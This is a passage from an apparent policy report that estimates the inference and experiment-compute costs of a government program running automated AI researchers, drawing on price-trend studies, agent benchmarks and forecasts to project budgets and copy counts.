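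If the agent needs only one hour, the cost at a 46 percent success rate falls to about $760, and delegation saves money. This would help explain why OpenAI's researchers delegate so much work that agents often fail to finish. People also don't always have to start again when an agent gets stuck. The 46 percent excludes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in, and a quick hint costs much less than three hours of someone's time.

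Review may well take more than half an hour. People at OpenAI complained to interviewers about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". The company also had to correct some of the mathematics that one of its internal models produced. It released a collection of results on October 6, and the next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Someone has to find errors like these before other researchers build on them. In a program of automated researchers, more agents would presumably do most of that checking, which would add to the inference bill.

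OpenAI based its September success rates on an AI classifier's rating of whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those were failures, the real cost of a completed task is higher. The rates also cover only tasks that people chose to give to agents. A fully automated researcher would have to do the remaining work too, including the high-level planning that OpenAI's agents rarely do, and nobody has published a success rate for that.

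Developers of other research agents generally disclose even less. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes cost accounting as a "reporting gap" and cites audits which found that evaluations of agents often omit cost. The survey examines 24 systems in detail. Developers had released code for 83 percent of them, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without an execution trace, which records what an agent did at each step, an outsider usually can't count the tokens and work out the price.

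Ding and colleagues also warn that a developer may make many attempts and then choose which result to report. If ten runs at $500 each produce one good paper, the paper cost $5,000, but a developer who reports only the successful run would give its cost as $500.

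## Projecting the bill as prices fall and use grows

The prices so far are from 2026, but a program that Congress funded tomorrow would pay most of its inference bill later. The price of having a model do a given task is falling fast, which would lower that bill, but the people who use agents most are quickly giving them more to do, which would raise it.

### How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

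In a study for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score, with any model, on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill such as chess at different dates since 2023. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to a fall of about 13-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. This example is steeper than the trend of 13-fold a year, which comes to 47-fold in 18 months.

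The rate is slowest for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest for math, at 16- to 19-fold. The price of a given score falls 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reaches it, but only 32 percent a quarter two years later. One explanation Roodman and Bye offer is that developers can briefly charge a premium for an ability no one else sells. A program that always uses the newest abilities would pay that premium.

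Better chips account for a small part of the decline. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from 2016, an improvement of roughly 50 percent a year. The rest of the decline, almost ninefold a year, comes from smaller models, better software, shorter reasoning and lower margins. A program that has already bought its chips can still get most of those savings, but it gets the hardware gains only when it replaces the chips.

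In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objects that prices may be falling partly because investors are covering AI companies' losses. A government running its own model couldn't count on that part of the decline. The objection is weaker if labs already earn a 50 percent margin on each token, as Epoch AI guesses OpenAI does.

None of the five benchmarks covers AI research, which is a more serious limitation for this purpose. Another reader pointed out that finished work also needs retries, checking and a person to sign off, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. That seems right, given how often OpenAI's agents still fail.

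### Why the newest model may cost as much as the last one

Economists who study token prices find much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores and finds that, at constant capability, the price per token fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models, and finds a fall of 71 percent a year.

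Both studies also followed prices without adjusting for capability, and those hardly fell:

| What the price buys | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| A given benchmark score, by the cheapest route (Roodman) | Since 2023 | Falls 92 percent (13-fold) |
| A token at constant capability, weighted by use (Zhang and colleagues) | February 2024 to October 2026 | Falls 71 percent |
| A token at constant capability, unweighted (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls 40 percent |
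| The average token that buyers actually chose (Zhang and colleagues) | February 2024 to October 2026 | Falls 17 percent |
| A token from the average model on sale (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | Rises 7 percent |

Almost all of the improvement in capability for a given price comes from new models, which tend to launch at a price close to that of the model they surpass. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5 percent of the weeks they observed, and that changes to widely used models were as likely to be increases as cuts.

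The difference between a 92 percent fall and a 40 percent fall may come partly from the number of tokens a model needs. Roodman measures the price of a whole answer, so a model that reasons in fewer tokens counts as cheaper, while Zhu measures the price per token. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but he had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, so he couldn't tell whether that price had risen or fallen. His data cover 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's study, so they don't contradict the 13-fold figure.

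If a new model needs half as many tokens per task at the same price per token, a copy that runs all year finishes twice as many tasks for the same bill. A program that counts copies therefore saves money only if it then runs fewer of them.

Average token prices can also fall while the top models become more expensive. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But its data include OpenAI's o1-pro at $150 per million input tokens, more than the $60 that GPT-3 cost in 2020. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, but conclude that much of the progress on benchmarks required more expensive models.

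A program racing for the frontier would be paying for the newest models. It could save a great deal of money by using last year's model, but its automated researchers would then be a year behind those of its rivals.

### How fast OpenAI's use has grown

OpenAI's own researchers have the newest models and few reasons to economize. Their use of agents has been doubling about once a month by Emberson's estimate, but the growth has been uneven. A chart that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced from OpenAI's September account shows the median researcher using almost nothing in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. Use then leveled off until late July and climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. By October the median was $2,400 a day, 48 times the April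 figure.

Most of that growth seems to come from token use rather than price. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. People are also giving agents longer tasks. Among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

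Spending can't keep doubling every month. Another year at that rate would multiply it by 4,096, bringing the median researcher's spending to $9.8 million a day, or about $2.5 billion over 250 workdays. Sixteen researchers at that level would spend as much as Anthropic does on all its computing, which Epoch AI estimates at close to $40 billion a year. The trend is more useful as evidence that use can jump when a better model arrives than as a basis for extrapolation.

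It also combines running time and cost per agent-workday, which a budget should separate. Between August and October, increases in each accounted for about half of the growth in average spending. A program that fixes its number of copies controls the running time, but it would still have to pay the higher cost per agent-workday.

### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued that hours like these will stay expensive because of how labs now improve their models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his case and disputes part of it.

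Ord's main claim is that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. A lab can spread the cost of that training over all its users, but to benefit from it, a user has to pay for the longer outputs every time.

He also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of computing, based on two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition:

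1. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20 percent to about 80 percent.
2. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 percent to about 66 percent, roughly half the gain.
3. Matching the full gain from inference would therefore take two increases of 100 times, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI accepts much of this. It agrees that for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, paying for more thinking often seems more efficient than paying for more training. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely through longer outputs, which someone has to pay for.

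Its main objection is that the cost doesn't stay high. Developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and find cheaper ways to serve them. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get 27 percent right in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI's rough estimate at the time was that the cost of a given capability fell five- to tenfold each year, and Roodman's later study found an even faster decline.

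The reply's doubts about the 10,000 are also justified, so a budget shouldn't depend on Ord's exact ratio. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, which show few data points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added computing as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's.

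But his main claim still holds despite the reply, because the two sides describe different buyers. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. It says that under the most aggressive cost reductions, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. A buyer who wants that particular job done would benefit from the lower price, but a program at the frontier would move on each year to a harder job that again costs $50,000.

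That doesn't necessarily make research more expensive. If a new model handles tasks three times as long and uses three times as much inference on each, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. Ord's argument implies a budget problem only if inference per task grows faster than the work it replaces, or if the program keeps the same number of tasks and makes all of them longer.

Epoch AI also raises two doubts about its own position. A model may need some minimum size to work well as an agent, and small models trained to imitate large ones seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Both problems would be worse for an automated researcher working alone for days than for a model answering exam questions.

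### What a shortage would do to a late buyer

Price projections usually assume that enough chips will be available. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as measured by Li's Inference Performance Index. A factor of about 1.8 came from newer chips being better suited to inference rather than from added arithmetic capacity, and future generations may not all bring the same improvement. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

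Demand seems to be growing faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the number of tokens Google processes was growing about tenfold a year, as was one estimate of the total for all providers. It estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as Meta's employees do, or as much as Apple allows some of its engineers, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. By Epoch AI's estimate, the 48,000 Nvidia racks sold by the end of 2025 could supply 20 billion per second with short contexts, but only 500 million with the long contexts that agents use. A shortage would therefore probably appear first in long-context work.

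These proxies are weak. Google's tokens include many search summaries, which need far less computing than a research agent, and nobody outside the companies knows the average size of the models behind the totals. Cheaper tokens also create some of the demand, because people find uses that weren't worth paying for before.

If the rates are roughly right, though, demand at today's prices would outgrow capacity by a factor of about 2.2 each year, and prices would have to rise to bring demand back down to capacity. If supply and demand are in balance now, and each 1 percent increase in price cuts demand by 1 percent, the price would rise about 2.2-fold in a year. If each 1 percent increase cuts demand by 2 percent instead, the price would rise about 1.5-fold. Epoch AI expects prices to rise for frontier models and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

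There may already be a hint of this in Zhu's data, where the price at constant capability didn't fall between January and July 2026. The evidence is thin, because his margin of error includes both a 17 percent fall and a 32 percent rise.

A government that started buying in 2028 would be buying after the labs. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI, and a company expecting such growth has good reason to sign contracts early. The program's order would be large enough to make the shortage worse. A million copies of Claude Fable 5 would need roughly 9,000 to 18,000 racks, or 19 to 38 percent of the 48,000 sold by the end of 2025. Paying more wouldn't quickly produce extra chips, because high-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck in making them, according to Li and Bye.

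The United States could use a DX rating to have the program's chip order filled first, but other customers would then wait longer and bear the cost of the shortage. A program that bought or reserved chips before the shortage would avoid the higher prices, although those chips would also be worth more in the other uses it gave up.

### A two-year projection

Suppose a program runs 100,000 copies all year at $250,000 each, the list-price estimate based on recorded coding sessions. Its bill starts at $25 billion a year in late 2026. The table shows the yearly rate of spending at later dates. The top four rows hold capability fixed, so the program buys the same work from whichever model does it most cheaply. In the bottom four, the program always runs 100,000 copies of the newest model.

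| Assumption | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed capability** | | |
| Price falls 13-fold a year (Roodman) | $1.9 billion | $150 million |
| Price falls fivefold a year (low end of Epoch AI's February estimate) | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Price falls 71 percent a year (Zhang and colleagues) | $7.3 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Price falls 40 percent a year (Zhu) | $15 billion | $9 billion |
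| **Newest model** | | |
| Cost per copy stays the same | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Cost per copy rises 75 percent a year | $44 billion | $77 billion |
| Same use, with a shortage raising prices 1.5-fold a year | $37 billion | $54 billion |
| Same use, with a shortage raising prices 2.2-fold a year | $54 billion | $118 billion |

The 75 percent is the midpoint of the estimated 60 to 90 percent increase in OpenAI's cost per agent-workday between August and October 2026. Applying it once a year instead of every two months assumes that new models and longer tasks caused the increase, and that such a jump happens about once a year. This is a guess, and a small change in the timing would change the result a lot.

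After two years the highest figure is almost 800 times the lowest. Changing the starting price scales every figure equally. Using the middle estimate from OpenAI's own spending, $2.2 million for an agent running all year, would make each about nine times as large. The choice between fixed capability and the newest model matters much more, and the program makes that choice itself.

The fixed-capability rows also understate the cost of the early years, because a program pays higher prices until they finish falling. If the price falls steadily by a factor of 13 over the first year, that year costs about $9 billion, even though spending has dropped to $1.9 billion a year by the end. The second year costs about $700 million. An appropriation based on the rate at the end of the first year would run out in the first few months.

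A program that rents its model also could not keep using the one it started with. Zhang and colleagues find that developers typically stop serving a version after 16 months, so the program would have to switch models at least once in two years and check that the replacement did the research as well as the old one. Owning the model's weights would avoid this.

A program racing for the frontier should budget from the newest-model rows, and I expect even a careful one to spend at least the $25 billion. It can still benefit from falling prices on some work, such as monitoring training runs, which agents already do well and which probably doesn't need the best model. If the program moved half of its work to cheaper models, their price fell 13-fold a year, and the newest model's cost per copy stayed the same, the bill in late 2028 would be about $12.6 billion instead of $25 billion. Almost all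 of that would pay for the half still done by the newest model. To find out how much work it can move, the program could rerun a sample of finished tasks on cheaper models and compare the results.

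## Choosing how many researchers to run beside their experiments

The two-year projection assumed 100,000 copies, but a program has to choose the number. Any chip that runs another copy of the model could run an experiment instead. If the program runs too few copies, it won't have enough good ideas to test on its remaining chips, and if it runs too many, it will pay for copies that sit idle while they wait for chips to run their experiments.

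### The rule for dividing the chips

The program gets the most progress from its budget when the last dollar spent on running researchers buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on experiments. If the last dollar spent on researchers buys less, the program should move money from researchers to experiments until the two are equal.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) restates this rule in terms of budget shares. In its model, human researchers, automated researchers and experiment compute together produce research effort, and doubling all three doubles it. If a lab minimizes the cost of its research effort, the share of its budget that it spends on each input therefore equals that input's elasticity, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when the lab adds 1 percent more of the input.

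Here is an example with invented elasticities and no human staff:

> research effort = (automated researchers)^0.1 × (experiment compute)^0.9

The program should spend 10 percent of its research budget on running researchers and 90 percent on experiments. An even split would give it five times as many researchers but only 56 percent as much experiment compute, and research effort would fall by 31 percent. Spending 5 percent or 20 percent on researchers would reduce effort by only 2 to 4 percent, so the program needs only a rough estimate of the best split.

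Outsiders could use the same rule in reverse to infer what a lab believes about the elasticities from how it spends. But Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running models for research. They do cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started below 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think spending on this inference is probably still low compared with salaries and experiments.

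### What forecasters and lab researchers expect

Dean forecasts the whole division of computing power at the leading company in the *AI 2027* scenario:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running automated researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
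| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The share for running researchers stops at 6 percent because Dean expects a larger share would leave the company with plenty of research labor but too little compute for experiments. By late 2027, the company spends almost $6 on experiments for every dollar on running researchers. At its rate of spending, each of the 600,000 copies has about $105,000 a year of experiment compute, on top of the $18,000 it costs to run.

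Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and its figures for 2024 are hard to reconcile with later evidence. Dean estimates that experiments used 4 percent of OpenAI's compute that year and training runs used 40 percent. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year. Some of the gap comes from definitions. Epoch AI counts any training that didn't directly produce a released model as an experiment, which probably includes some of what Dean counts as training runs. A program that used the 35 percent figure would need to decide whether to count its own failed and unreleased training runs as experiments or as training runs.

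Most researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) also expected experiments to be the constraint. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, a 900-fold increase in research labor. Most said that the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on progress. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

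The researchers also suggested ways to get more out of the same chips. The copies could catch subtle bugs, watch every experiment and stop the unpromising ones early, or choose work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. They could also run many more small experiments, which are limited more by coding time than by chips. The researchers disagreed about how much this would help. One argued that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another pointed out that some methods work only at large scale. Training on human feedback, for example, might not have improved GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4.

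Overall, the five guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, a 900-fold increase in labor that gives a 2-fold gain implies an elasticity of 0.10, and a 20-fold gain implies 0.44:

> ln 2 ÷ ln 900 = 0.10
>
> ln 20 ÷ ln 900 = 0.44

By the budget rule, a program should then spend 10 to 44 percent of its research compute on running researchers. Dean's late-2027 split of 15 percent is in that range. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts the elasticity of compute at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labor, also in the range. But these are averages, and the first copies probably contribute more than later ones, so a program that already has many copies should aim for the lower part of the range.

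The interviews are a weak basis for a budget because they covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks. In the scenario, the company also had enough extra compute to run all the copies, so none of the five had to say how many experiments they would give up to run another researcher.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

The budget rule is simple when the elasticities stay the same, but they may change as a program adds copies. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which K is research compute, L is research labor and γ is the weight on compute:

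> research effort = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is above 1, labor can substitute for compute without limit. When it is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise. The table gives the effect of adding labor while compute stays fixed, if the two have equal weight:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor |
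|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

At the top of the table, a program short of chips for experiments could keep making progress by running more copies, but at the bottom, any copies beyond the number its experiments can keep busy are wasted.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the labs bought much more of it per employee, as expected if labor and compute are good substitutes. This gave a σ of 2.58.

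They then assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the latest training run, since a larger model may require larger tests. They counted how many of these experiments a lab could afford, instead of its raw compute. By that measure, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, and σ came out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

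The two results are at opposite ends of the table, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, but the second estimate relies on that number varying. Their staff counts also include people who don't do research. All the labor in the data is human, whereas a copy of an AI researcher costs much less than a person, and a program can add thousands of copies in a day.

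In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including experiments, and write that the evidence for any of them isn't overwhelming. Until there is better evidence, a program should avoid a split that works only if σ is high. Favoring experiments would mean less progress than was possible if σ turns out to be high, but favoring copies would leave most of them idle if σ is near zero.

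### What agents spend on experiments

In July 2026, METR measured how much agents spent on tokens and on experiments. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the record from about 45 minutes to under 2.

METR defines the expenditure horizon as the amount of money at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. Below that amount the agent is the better buy, and above it the human is. To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants and had a model estimate how many hours the other records took. A 1 percent speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

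To test the agents, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each over five days, counting both tokens and chips. Each had continuous use of 32 H100s and started from a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent with a horizon of $2,300.

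Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, or between $2.30 and $9 for every dollar of tokens. By contrast, the two human contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips while setting 25 records between them, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They estimated that six of the records took an average of 24 hours of work each. If those six were typical, chips were less than a tenth of the contestants' total cost, including their time.

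A model's time is far cheaper than a person's, so experiments should take a larger share of an agent's budget than of a human researcher's. But the agents also wasted chips. METR says its setup was probably inefficient because the agents could use all 32 H100s at any time. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different settings of the same few options. The 70 to 90 percent share is better evidence of what agents use when chips are plentiful than of what they need.

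The horizons are also uncertain because they depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1 percent speedup takes $1,000 of human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. METR points out that the agents started from a program that other agents had already improved, which left fewer easy gains. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 50 to 60 percent of the speedup the two best agents found, because some of their changes were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target.

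For a program, how the agents' progress changed over time matters more than the dollar amounts. These agents found cheap improvements quickly and then slowed down, so giving each one a larger budget would have helped little. Newer models may keep making progress for longer, but a program should test this on its own problems before deciding how much experiment compute to give each copy.

### Thinking more to experiment less

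The quality of a researcher also affects how many experiments it needs. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test decided what to try, and a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use a single H100 for 40 hours and take up to 120 hours in total.

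For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same rules with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best attempt. They compared how much chip time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

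An efficiency of 2.3 is like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, at least on tasks like these. It is also evidence against the advice in Inference Magazine to run no copies until their ideas beat those of the best human researchers, because on this test a model already chooses experiments better than experts do. But the tasks are small and easy to score, and somebody else has already picked the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component that wasn't already in the published literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

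Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether a model can save chips by thinking longer. Opus 5.0 became more efficient as they raised its effort from low to medium to maximum. They then tested keeping it thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by another factor of 1.38, while the total cost of a run rose 53 percent.

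Whether that is a good trade depends on the size of the experiments:

1. A run with the extra thinking cost 42 percent more than one with Opus 5.5, which averaged $282. That makes it about $400, or roughly $140 more than Opus 5.0 cost at maximum effort.
2. Being 1.38 times as efficient means reaching the same score with 28 percent less chip time.
3. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, 40 hours on an H100 cost $100, so the extra thinking saves about $28.
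4. The saving would reach $140 if the experiments cost about $500, or 200 H100-hours.

The extra thinking was not worth its cost in the test, but it would be in research that uses more than about 200 H100-hours per project, if larger experiments don't need more thinking. Serious tests of a frontier model use far more than that. The estimate is rough, because the 95 percent interval for the 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain. Still, it is a reason to let researchers with large experiments think at length, even though that makes each copy more expensive to run.

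Experiments accounted for at most $100 of the $282 cost of an Opus 5.5 run, or about 35 percent, compared with 70 to 90 percent in most of METR's runs. Much of this difference comes from how the tests were designed. Jaffe and Sherburn limited chip time but not the number of tokens the models could write, while METR supplied 32 chips around the clock. Agents could not choose freely between tokens and chips in either test, so neither test shows the best way to divide spending between them.

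### Running many copies on the same problem

Adding copies also helps less if they repeat each other's work. Copies of one model share the same training and tend to have similar ideas. Suppose a problem has 1,000 promising approaches and each copy picks one at random. A thousand copies would try only about 632 different approaches, and the other 368 or so copies would duplicate another copy's work. With 10,000 copies, about 9,000 would be duplicates. Real copies would do worse, because they favor some approaches over others.

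In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the returns diminish. They gave agents 12 automatically scored tasks, including writing faster code for chips and formalizing mathematical proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours, usually with Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using up to 100 agents and kept the best result each time.

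When the agents worked independently, the first 20 achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain that about 100 achieved. When they worked in teams of ten that shared a forum, the best of ten teams scored on average 27 percent higher than the best of 100 independent agents. But larger teams did not do better still. Ten teams of ten outscored one team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried the larger team, by a margin that works out to 8 to 30 percent. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 also did worse than 100 independent agents.

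Sharing lets agents build on one another's discoveries, but it can also lead too many of them to adopt the same solution. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. This copying spreads a good idea through a team of ten, but it can stop a team of 100 from looking for a better one. Putting a manager in charge didn't solve the problem. On three tasks, teams in which one agent assigned all the work did worse than independent agents, because workers had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the manager.

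For independent attempts whose scores follow a bell curve, Wang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the best of N:

> expected best = average score + standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

The square root is about 3.0 for 100 attempts and 5.3 for a million, so ten thousand times as many copies would less than double the gain over the average score. This is a strong argument against running a million copies only if they all attempt the same task. A program could instead split them into teams of ten, each working on one of 100,000 different problems. The returns would then depend on how many of those problems were worth solving, and the study provides no evidence on that.

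Extrapolating from 100 agents to a million is risky for several other reasons. Wang and colleagues ran each team size above ten only one to five times, and in the teams of 64 and 100 the forum's index didn't list every post. They used automatic scoring to pick the winner, but much of AI research has no quick and reliable score. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained less from teams on tasks it found easy. The agents also didn't have to share a fixed supply of chips for large experiments, whereas agents in a national program would. A copy that botched its work there, as OpenAI's agents still often do, would waste experiment compute as well as tokens.

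### A few hundred thousand fast copies or many millions of slow ones

The number of copies of an AI researcher that a program can use depends largely on how much compute each copy needs for experiments. Suppose a program sets aside half of Berg and Ho's cluster, or 13.5 million H100-equivalents, for researchers and their experiments, and keeps the other half for training. Epoch AI's estimate implies that running one copy of Claude Fable 5 takes 1.6 to 3.3 H100-equivalents.

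| H100-equivalents for each copy's experiments | Copies | Share of the 13.5 million that runs researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in TasteVal) | 3.1 million to 5.2 million | 62 to 77% |
| 9 (Dean's late 2027) | 1.1 million to 1.3 million | 15 to 27% |
| 32 (as in METR's test) | 380,000 to 400,000 | 5 to 9% |
| 100 | 130,000 | 2 to 3% |

With millions of copies, each would have about one chip for experiments. That is enough for the small tests that come first in most projects, but the program could not properly test a method that works only at large scale unless it took the chips from most copies. The middle two rows fit the interviews and Dean's forecast better, and they give between about 400,000 and 1.3 million copies. Models that took less compute to run would hardly change the lower figure. Even if running a copy took no compute, a program that gave each one 32 H100-equivalents for experiments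 could support only about 420,000.

A program that runs fewer copies can use some of the chips it saves to make each one faster. On the inference chips that Dean imagines for 2027, speed costs little at first. The table compares three ways to use the 4,000 chips that run researchers early that year:

| Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.76 million | 45 | 79 million |
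| 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| 4,000 | 1,350 | 5.4 million |

Going from the first row to the second makes each copy five times as fast and reduces total output by only 13 percent. Dean assumes a roughly even preference for speed and number of copies, and therefore chooses the middle row. Dean expects the preference to shift toward speed in 2028, as each extra copy adds less.

Duplicated effort strengthens the case for the middle row. Whitfill and Wu account for this by raising research effort to a power λ of at most 1. If progress is proportional to speed times the number of copies raised to the power λ, the 300,000 copies make more progress than the 1.76 million when λ is below 0.92, which requires only mild duplication. They also make more progress than the 4,000 very fast copies when λ is above 0.41. Nobody has measured λ for automated researchers, but the middle row is the best choice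 anywhere between those two values.

That calculation assumes all the extra speed is useful, but a faster copy still waits just as long for its experiments. Speed also doesn't help an agent that has run out of ideas. On one task, Wang and colleagues found that giving an agent 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while giving it a partner for the same 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points. Doubling the agent's speed would have helped about as little as doubling its time.

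Newer and larger models seem to make better use of long runs. In TasteVal, 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 of their 40 chip-hours, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars, while Opus 4.1 soon stopped. If this trend continues, the argument for speed should become stronger.

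A few hundred thousand fairly fast copies is therefore a better starting point than many millions of slow ones, mainly because millions of copies would each have too little compute for experiments. The case for running fewer copies is stronger than the case for making them faster, but it would fail if σ is as high as Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, or if most useful research needs only one chip at a time.

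The program could adjust the number of copies once it was running. Long queues for experiment chips would suggest too many copies. Busy chips wouldn't prove that it had enough good researchers, though, because agents can fill any number of chips with poor experiments, as GPT-5.5 did with its 650 variants. A better test would be to give similar groups of copies different amounts of experiment compute and compare what they discover, much as Ho and Whitfill propose with randomized compute budgets.

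## Putting the bill into a national program's budget

The estimates so far price computing by the purchase cost of chips, a company's average spending or a lab's charge per token. A budget needs a single price, and the yearly cost of a rack is a good choice because a planner can get a quote for one and work out how many copies of the AI researcher it will run.

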